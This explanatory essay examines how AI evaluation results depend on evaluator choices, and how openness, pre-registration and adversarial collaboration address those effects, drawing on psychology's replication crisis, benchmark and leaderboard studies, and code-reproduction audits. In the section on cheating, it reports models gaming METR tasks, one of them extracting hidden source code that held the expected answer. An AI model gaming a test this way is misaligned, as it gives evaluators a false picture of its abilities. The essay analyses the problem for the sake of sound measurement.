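# Reproducibility, pre-registration and adversarial collaboration in the evaluation of AI systems

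## What do the three practices mean, and which fault does each address?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and governments use them to judge whether it is dangerous. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Two competent teams can run the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores, and readers often cannot find out why. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

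Psychologists faced a similar problem about fifteen years ago, and some AI researchers now want to adopt their remedies. One is openness, in which researchers publish their code, data and settings so that others can rerun the test. Another is pre-registration, in which they publish a time-stamped plan before they know the results. The third is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the test together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. Each remedy addresses a particular fault, and the faults are easiest to see in a single evaluation.

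### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know how well a language model handles science, and it picks GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Sending the questions and counting the correct answers involves decisions that are easy to overlook. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a group that runs benchmarks independently, describes these decisions.

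The team first has to specify the exact model, and a product name is not precise enough. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), Michelle Vaccaro of MIT recommends recording the exact version and the date of access, because companies may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If the model's weights are public, several firms may sell access to it, and their copies do not behave alike. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, so an evaluator who marks those replies as wrong is partly measuring the host rather than the model.

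Epoch AI compared four testing programs and found that each worded the prompt, the text around each question, differently. The sampling settings differed too. The default temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, was 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other, all of which are acceptable values.

Some tests also need a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Four-option questions hardly need one, but tests in which the model repairs software do, and Epoch AI rates the scaffold as a very large influence on scores in those tests. A model with web access may find the answers online. This is one form of contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Some testers guard against contamination through training data by using a held-out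 test, whose items they keep from developers.

A grader then scores the replies. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the grader is a few lines of code that look for a letter, so a model that phrases a correct answer in an unexpected way can lose the mark. For open-ended questions, the grader is often another language model. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

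Suppose the model gets 152 of the 198 questions right, or 77%. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), about 3 percentage points, so the model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 83%. If the team then writes that "the model is good at science", it is claiming more than the score supports.

A specification is one complete set of these choices (model, prompt, settings, scoring, analysis). Three model versions, ten prompts, four temperatures and two graders already give 240 specifications, and a paper typically reports one.

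### The same score, checked three ways

If another group runs the test again with the same model version, questions, code and settings and gets 76%, the result is reproducible. The US National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. The results need not be identical, because language models choose words partly by chance. On this benchmark, Epoch AI saw repeated runs of one unchanged set-up differ by several points.

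A replication tests the same claim again with newly gathered data or a newly built test. If somebody writes 198 new questions of the same kind and difficulty and the model gets 70%, its score is 7 points below the original. The standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this wide roughly one time in nine. The National Academies warn that a single failed replication does not conclusively refute a finding, and that a successful one does not guarantee it. A score of 50%, however, would be reason to suspect that the new questions were harder than their writers meant, or that the old ones were in the model's training data.

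A chemist who read about the 77% score starts using the model at work. The chemist's questions are half-formed, depend on what happened in the lab last week, and don't come with four answers to choose from. Whether the score is any guide to the model's performance on them depends on generalisation, which means whether a finding holds for models, tasks or conditions that nobody tested. Rerunning the benchmark does not help answer this, and new questions in the old format help only a little.

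Writers define these terms differently. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use "replicability" when a new team repeats the original set-up with its own materials, and "reproducibility" when the team also changes the method or the data, which is close to the reverse of the National Academies' usage. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, adds the term "robust" for a result that survives a different analysis of the same data. A result would be robust in this sense if it held when somebody put the same 198 questions to the model with a different prompt.

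### Why psychology changed its habits

Psychologists took up these reforms after discovering how easily their ordinary methods produced evidence for false claims. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017) dates the change to 2010–2012. In 2011 social psychology's most prestigious journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people responding to events that had not yet happened. Other researchers could not replicate them. Around the same time Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist, confessed to decades of fabricating data. Fraud was easier to understand, but psychologists also wanted to know how Bem, a respected and, by Nelson and colleagues' account, well-intentioned scientist, had gathered so much evidence for an obviously false hypothesis.

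In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) deliberately produced a false positive to show how selective reporting makes this possible. They played 20 students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and reported that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth, with p = 0.04. (The p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.) The students were real and the statistics were legitimate, but the result was misleading because of what they left out of the report.

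In any study, researchers must decide when to stop collecting data, which measure to report and what to control for. Simmons and colleagues called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. P-hacking means trying different choices until a result looks significant, then reporting only that result. In 15,000 simulated studies with no real effect, freedom to pick among two outcome measures and their average raised the false positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Combining four such freedoms raised it to 61%. P-hacking doesn't require bad intent, because people who want a result tend to find good reasons for whichever ambiguous choice produces it.

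The Open Science Collaboration, with 270 contributors, then repeated 100 studies from three journals to measure how well published results held up. Nosek, Aarts and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, report that 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. Given the statistical power of the new studies, about 89 should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The effects were on average half the original size. The other 64% of the original findings are not necessarily false, since a replication can miss a real effect, and 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replications' margins of error. But a shortfall of 54 studies is hard to attribute to chance.

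AI evaluators have the same freedoms and can use them more cheaply. Vaccaro points out that another run can take seconds and cost pennies, and that the abandoned prompts don't appear in the paper. The problem can arise even when no one calculates a p-value. If ten prompts are equally good and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 2 points, a team that tries all ten and reports the best score will overstate the model's performance by about 3 points on average. Teams usually guard against this by tuning the prompt on some items and reporting the score on others. NAAIMES lists failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in its area.

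### Matching practice to fault

Openness addresses results that nobody can rerun. The National Academies note that a number of systematic attempts to reproduce computational results in various fields failed more than half the time, mainly because the original researchers had given too little detail about data and code. For an evaluation, openness means publishing the exact model version, prompts, settings, questions and grading code, and preferably the model's full replies. Even then, if the grading code misreads some answers, everyone who reruns it will get the same wrong score. Vaccaro also argues that others can repeat the final procedure without learning which prompts and models the team tried and dropped.

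Pre-registration addresses choices made after seeing results. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, define it as committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the outcomes, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry. They give two reasons for doing this. People who have seen a result sincerely misremember what they expected, and a p-value means little unless the reader knows how many tests the researchers ran.

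A registered plan lets a reader separate confirmatory analysis, which the researchers fixed in advance to test a claim, from exploratory analysis, which looks for new claims in the data. Suppose the team registered the claim that its model beats an older one by five points, and then noticed that the model does poorly on organic chemistry. The team can report this weakness as exploratory. Among a dozen subfields, one will often look weak by chance, so the finding needs to be tested on new questions before anyone relies on it. Some journals go further and offer registered reports, which they review and accept based on the plan, before the results exist. Researchers then have much less reason to search for an exciting finding.

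Pre-registration helps only if researchers follow their plans. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of pre-registered studies in which 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome measure. They conceded in 2017 that the evidence linking pre-registration to better reproducibility was correlational, with too few experiments to settle the question. A team can also register a bad test. For example, it could tune the scaffold for its own model, give a competitor's model the default one, and still publish all the code and follow the plan exactly.

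Adversarial collaboration addresses tests that favour one side, whether or not anyone intended them to. Two groups might disagree, for example, about whether a model reasons or merely recalls. Those who think it reasons test it on familiar types of problem, while the sceptics use puzzles with misleading wording. Both groups register their plans and share their code, both get the results they predicted, and nobody changes their mind. To collaborate, they would have to find a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side, and agree on a single test of it before seeing any results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked out a protocol for such studies. The 2015 replication project used a milder safeguard, in which the replicators asked the original authors to review each protocol before the replication began.

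Opponents can share an untested assumption, however. If both groups take for granted that multiple-choice questions measure scientific ability, their agreement is not evidence that this is true. Both groups will also miss a bug in the grading code unless somebody looks for one. People with a third view may reject the test that the two sides accepted.

None of these practices shows whether a result generalises. Even if a team published everything, registered its plan and designed the test with its sharpest critic, the 77% would still describe one version of one model answering 198 four-option questions. Finding out how well the model does in the chemist's lab requires testing it on the chemist's work.

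## How much can an evaluator's choices change a result?

Some of an evaluator's choices change a score by a point or two, and others reverse the finding. Many have these effects even when no one is looking for a flattering result.

### Prompts, scaffolds and hosts

Prompt wording and temperature have a fairly small effect on scores in simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI concluded that the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied by about as much across repeated runs with the same settings. The Decoder's article *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range as an effect of configuration, without mentioning that the differences were not statistically significant.

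With a margin of error of about 6 points either way on each score, two models that answered separate sets of 198 questions would have to differ by about 8 points for the gap to be significant. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can detect a smaller gap by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 30 of these, split 21 to 9. The gap is 12 questions, or 6 points, and the standard error is √30, or about 5.5 questions, so the gap just passes the usual threshold for significance. The margin of error shrinks slowly as questions are added, and reducing it to 1 point either way would take about 6,800 questions.

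Developers seem to report their GPQA scores honestly. Epoch AI reran the benchmark on a selection of leading models and found no significant difference from the developer's score for any of them. GPQA has so few questions, though, that this comparison could have missed an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points.

The scaffold matters far more when a model has to act over many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must repair 500 faults in real software. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The standard error on 500 problems is about 2 points, so chance does not explain gaps that wide.

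No choice of scaffold is neutral. Evaluators who adapt the scaffold to each model risk tuning it to the test, while those who use one scaffold for all may understate what some models can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the scaffold according to the claim being tested. To show that one model outperforms another, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared scaffold or a standard set of them. To show what a model is capable of, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably build. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's simulated hacking tasks when the scaffold condenses earlier work into a summary, so a scaffold without that feature would understate the model's capability.

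This principle seems right to me, but OpenAI has an interest in how people apply it. The company suggests its own open-source Codex software as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. Codex is the interface that OpenAI's customers use, and a competitor's model may do less well inside it.

The choice of host can produce the widest gaps. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, another open-weight model, on the GPQA questions through about 15 hosts. According to The Decoder's reading of the chart, the model scored around 80% through two of them and below 40% through two others. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. It does not score errors this way in its regular benchmarking, and did so here to show how much hosts can affect a result. In another case, Amazon's service did not receive the correct instruction about how hard gpt-oss should reason, and the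 model performed the same at all three levels of effort.

### How much the model may spend

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model may read and write on each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised these caps well beyond the usual levels. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one scaffold, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In half of the attempts they told the model whether each submission was correct, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved.

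| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap | Gain from raising the cap | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
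| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

*Gains are in points, averaged over models and over attempts with and without feedback. The HealthBench gain from resubmitting is in the share of attempts that passed a cut-off score.*

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and McFadyen and colleagues give it a margin of ±11 points. The gains from resubmitting also depend on how attempts are scored. An attempt counted as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a doctor using the model would see only the final answer.

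The reported gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget the evaluator chooses. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of its work in this area, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the cap rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks because they start from the largest budgets in common use. Both can be correct, but a reader who saw only the first result would think budgets matter much more than a reader who saw only the second.

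Hacking tests show some of the largest effects. OpenAI's playbook cites an improvement of up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The figure comes from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, in which AISI had models attack simulated networks, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. At 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average, and a 59% gain would raise that to about 15.6. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, and getting the improvement took more money but no particular skill from the person running the attack.

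The token cap also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI estimates a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the strongest models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher cap. Testing every model at the same low cap therefore hides part of the progress.

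### What to do about cheating

A model sometimes finds the answer file, or exploits a bug in the scoring program, instead of doing the task. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the run, and that decision can change the result more than the choice of scaffold or budget.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of advanced models, publishes the best-known time-horizon estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives the model over a hundred software tasks, most of which human experts have completed against the clock, and runs it six times on each. It then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human t hours:

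p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

The horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, which is e^(a/b). Because a/b is an exponent, adding 0.7 to it roughly doubles the horizon. The fit is fragile for the longest tasks because there are few of them. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, changed its testing software, and revised its estimates for 14 existing models (METR, 2026). It still considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

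METR's software flags suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them. OpenAI recounts that this review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from roughly 13 hours to about 6. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, was a more extreme case. METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

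| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but based this instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often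 a model cheats, so the evaluator's choices may also change the amount of cheating.

### Searching for a result

All of these differences can arise even when the evaluator doesn't care how the test comes out. A misleading result becomes more likely if the evaluator does care, or stops looking once a result seems interesting.

Suppose a team compares its own model with another that is equally good. If it runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. The chance of at least one that favours its own model is about 30%. The tests are rarely independent, since ten prompts on the same questions tend to produce similar scores, and this lowers both chances. A team that reports all 14 tests can correct for them, most simply by requiring p to be below 0.05/14, or 0.0036, for each.

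Vaccaro lists 31 choices that can lead to the extra tests, in seven groups that run from selecting the model to writing up the results. Some are familiar from psychology, such as dropping outliers after seeing the data. Others are particular to AI. For example, an experimenter can allow one condition more tokens, clear the model's memory between trials, or rerun prompts that the model refused to answer. She thinks the danger is greatest in behavioural experiments, which test things like how a model negotiates or whether it shares human biases. A conventional benchmark has fixed questions and a standard score, while behavioural researchers usually write their own prompts and decide what to count.

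To show how much these choices matter, she tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. Her index is zero if the number has no influence and usually falls between 0.3 and 0.6 in people. She combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. The index ranged from negative values, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, a stronger effect than is typical in people. From the same results, one researcher could pick three models from different companies and report that anchoring is consistent across architectures, while another could report that it doesn't exist.

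Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative, and I would not read too much into the width of the range. Each specification rests on a single estimation question, and few researchers would publish a result based on just one. Some of the variation also reflects real differences between models. If one company's models are prone to anchoring and another's are not, both results are true, and the mistake is to report only one.

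*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more systematic test. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by marking whether a party manifesto takes a right-wing position on the economy, and then run statistics on the labels. An evaluator who uses a language model as a grader does much the same thing. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. They then checked whether each conclusion matched the one drawn from human labels.

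"Large Language Model Hacking: Quantifying the Hidden Risks of Using LLMs for Text Annotation" defines the risk of "LLM hacking" as the probability that a reasonable configuration, picked at random, leads to a wrong conclusion. This risk was about 31% for the most capable models tested and 50% for the smallest. The paper also measures feasibility, which is whether someone who wants a particular wrong conclusion could get it from at least one reasonable configuration. With a handful of prompt paraphrases and a free choice among the models, a researcher could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. The researcher could also make a true effect disappear in 98.1% of cases, and turn it into a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

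Part of the 31% comes from how the study defines truth. A hypothesis counts as true if the human labels give p below 0.05, so p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 lead to opposite answers, and a second team of human labellers would probably also flip some of these. Baumann and colleagues found error rates approaching 70% near the threshold. The threshold does not explain the sign reversals as easily, because small disagreements about labels should not turn a clear effect into its opposite.

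Careful prompting did not help much. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's labelling accuracy. Human labels gave better protection. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% when human and model labels were mixed without a statistical correction. Corrections reduced false positives to the nominal level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

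### Twenty-seven entries on one leaderboard

The best-documented dispute about selection in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it about 64% of the time.

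*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers of Chatbot Arena let some companies enter several unnamed variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

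If all 27 variants were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the best score would on average be 2.0 standard errors too high. This excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. On a 198-question test, if all 27 variants had a true score of 77%, the best would on average score 83%. The inflation would be smaller if the variants all answered the same questions, because much of the error in their scores would be shared. On the leaderboard, each variant collects its own votes, so independence is a fair approximation.

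Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models on the leaderboard without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 22 points above the model's true score.

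How much companies gained is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the boost is only around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique, attributes the simulated gain to the spread that the simulation assumes among the variants. It describes the simulation as random draws from a bell curve, while Singh and colleagues' paper describes simulated votes, so the critique may be based on an earlier draft.

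The best variant's lead over the average combines luck with real differences in strength. Let σ be the standard error of each score and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true strength. The best of 27 will score about 2.0 × √(σ² + τ²) above the average variant. A fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. If the variants are identical and σ is 11, the whole 22 points is luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ falls to about 6. If the variants also differ by a τ of 20, the lead is about 42 points, and less than 4 of them are luck. Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 or so that this arithmetic gives for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The 50- and 100-point gains require variants that truly differ, and then most of the gain is real.

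Arena considers a real gain good, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. It is also right that luck fades as new votes arrive. If a variant was selected on 3,000 lucky votes and then collects 27,000 ordinary ones, a tenth of the original excess in its score remains. But the excess is largest at launch, when a new model is likely to get the most attention.

A real gain on the leaderboard may only mean that the model has become better at pleasing its voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set that closely tracks the leaderboard. They saw limited benefit on other tasks. Companies that enter more model variants receive more leaderboard data.

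Readers could adjust a launch score for luck if they knew how many variants the company had entered and how many votes each had received, but private entries were not disclosed. Singh and colleagues asked the organisers to publish every score permanently, including scores for private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time for each company.

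## How far have open code, data and logs made AI results reproducible?

Most empirical papers at leading AI conferences now come with open code, which few did ten years ago. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and classed 52,328 of them as empirical. Over that period, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%, and the share with both rose from 11% to 64%.

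To cover so many papers, the researchers had a language model read the text of each one and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it described the hardware. They refined the questions on 400 papers that people had labelled, then checked a random sample of 160 papers by hand. The model marked code as open if the paper mentioned a link to it. It did not open the link, so an empty repository counted the same as a complete one.

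Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the empirical papers from 2024 were reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They did not rerun any of them. They took two success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers that share code and data and 33% for papers that share only data, and weighted them by how common each kind of paper was:

- 2014: 0.86 × 0.11 + 0.33 × 0.57 = 0.28
- 2024: 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.64

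Papers with closed data add nothing to the sum, although their true rate is unknown. The two rates are fixed, so the estimate rises whenever more authors share code, whether or not the code works.

The rates come from 22 papers. The 86% is six of seven papers, and the 33% is five of fifteen. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, respectively. The 2024 estimate would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their intervals and 78% if both were at the top. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain and say they found no better data to base it on.

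### What happened when people reran the papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or the hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. A paper counted as partly reproduced if at least one of its experiments held up and others failed.

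Of the seven papers with open code and data, five were full successes and one was a partial success. A full success means that the results of every experiment the team completed agreed with the paper. The team left some experiments unfinished in all seven, usually because some of the code was missing or time ran out. Of the fifteen papers without code, one was a full success and four were partial successes.

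Other attempts to run released code have been less successful. Gundersen and colleagues cite three, mostly from outside AI, in which researchers repeated 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies they tried. Using 30% instead of 86% in the formula lowers the 2024 estimate to 28%, the published figure for 2014. The 30% is only a rough substitute, because the three attempts measured different things. According to Coakley and colleagues, one tested only whether the code would run, not whether its results matched the paper. But the headline estimate depends mostly on the success rate for papers with code and data, and there is little evidence for that rate.

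AI agents have since made it easier to try reproducing many more papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it fixed in advance one result to reproduce, the margin that would count as success and a budget of computing time, choosing the experiment that needed the least computing time while still supporting the paper's main claim. Another language model then graded the runs by tracing each number to the program that produced it. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results where authors had released their code, data and trained model, and 15% where they had released no code.

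Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the materials were available, and many of the failures were the agents' own, so these figures are not reproducibility rates for the papers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, and in 63 of the 400 runs the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Each agent also had one try per paper, and none of the four was a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The 41% is better read as a lower bound. The gap between papers with and without code is more informative, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

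A larger effort covered papers from the ICML 2026 conference. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's instructions for participating agents, says that many AI papers come without code or are hard to reproduce. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people using coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them, or 12%. The papers had about 16 claims each, so the 51% figure reflects a lenient standard and the 12% figure a strict one. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

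| Who reran the papers | What the authors had shared | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues | Code and data | 6 of 7, at least partly |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Data only | 5 of 15, at least partly |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | Code, data and trained model | 14 of 34, one result each |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | Code and data | 9 of 33, one result each |
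| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | No code | 5 of 33, one result each |
| ICML 2026 participants, as reported by Abid | Varied | 266 of 2,226, every claim |

People who rerun papers also make mistakes. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the ICML papers. The organisers also withdrew one claim that a paper was wrong, because the rerun had compared running times in different units. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) includes that case and reports on an audit at the STAI-X conference that was designed to avoid such errors.

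Dong and colleagues first asked authors to list, for each table and figure, the command that produces it, the expected output, the acceptable margin and anything that might prevent a rerun. An AI agent then ran the code, and human reviewers decided which problems to send back to the authors. The agent checked 133 results in 36 papers, and 85 of the checks did not succeed. In 68 of these, the agent judged that the authors had nothing to fix. They might have declared, for example, that the data was private or that the full experiment would take too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for a correction or an explanation. A script can reproduce a paper's table exactly just by printing numbers that the authors saved earlier.

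The reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers and eventually closed all 20, although in some cases nobody confirmed that the full result could be reproduced. Authors had a reason to reply because STAI-X would not publish a paper until they had dealt with the problems.

Incomplete code is a common obstacle. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Code was available for 87 papers, but the agent found code for every traced result in only 8. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies the agent reported and judged only 1.7% incorrect. This suggests that the reported discrepancies are mostly real, but the count of 8 is less certain because the agent may have overlooked some code.

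### What checklists and challenges changed

Conferences have tried to improve documentation by asking authors to report on it. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, on which authors state, for example, whether they have shared code and described their data. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR has invited an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

Coakley and colleagues tested whether the checklists sped up improvements in reporting. They compared the yearly rate of change before and after the new rule for seven kinds of information at each of the five conferences. The rate was higher afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Hardware reporting, however, improved faster at every conference. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that described their hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the rule and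 11.7 points a year after it.

This is weak evidence that checklists do nothing. Open data was already near its ceiling, so its rate of change is not very informative, and the ICML figures cover only two years after the change. The comparison also cannot show whether progress would have slowed without the checklists. Gundersen and colleagues cite the NeurIPS programme's own report as finding that the checklist made shared code more common. However, code sharing was already rising by more than 4 points a year before 2019, so something else must explain much of the increase.

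Authors fill in the checklists themselves, and Iversen and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely compare the answers with the code. Dong and colleagues describe a test of an AI assistant that assessed NeurIPS checklists against the papers. The assistant gave more favourable verdicts when the testers rewrote the authors' explanations without changing the papers.

The ML Reproducibility Challenge gives researchers credit for testing other people's claims. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), papers must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the organisers then choose among them. They welcome work that confirms a published claim as well as work that fails to. Because participants choose which papers to test, their success rate is not a reliable estimate of the field's.

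### Why an identical rerun can give a different answer

Even when the code is complete, a language model may not give the same answer twice. The familiar cause is that the model chooses words partly at random. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove this randomness, because the model then always takes the word it scores highest, but in practice small differences remain.

One source of variation between runs is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. With 16 digits, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Companies that host models process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change how the hardware divides up its sums. The scores the model gives to possible next words can then differ in their last digits. Usually this has no effect, but when two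 words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that word. If this happened once in 10,000 words, a 2,000-word chain of reasoning would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of at least one switch.

Switches like these add noise, and over many questions they should help about as often as they hurt. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can reduce them by fixing the hardware, software and batch size, but customers of a hosted model cannot, since they don't know who else is sending requests.

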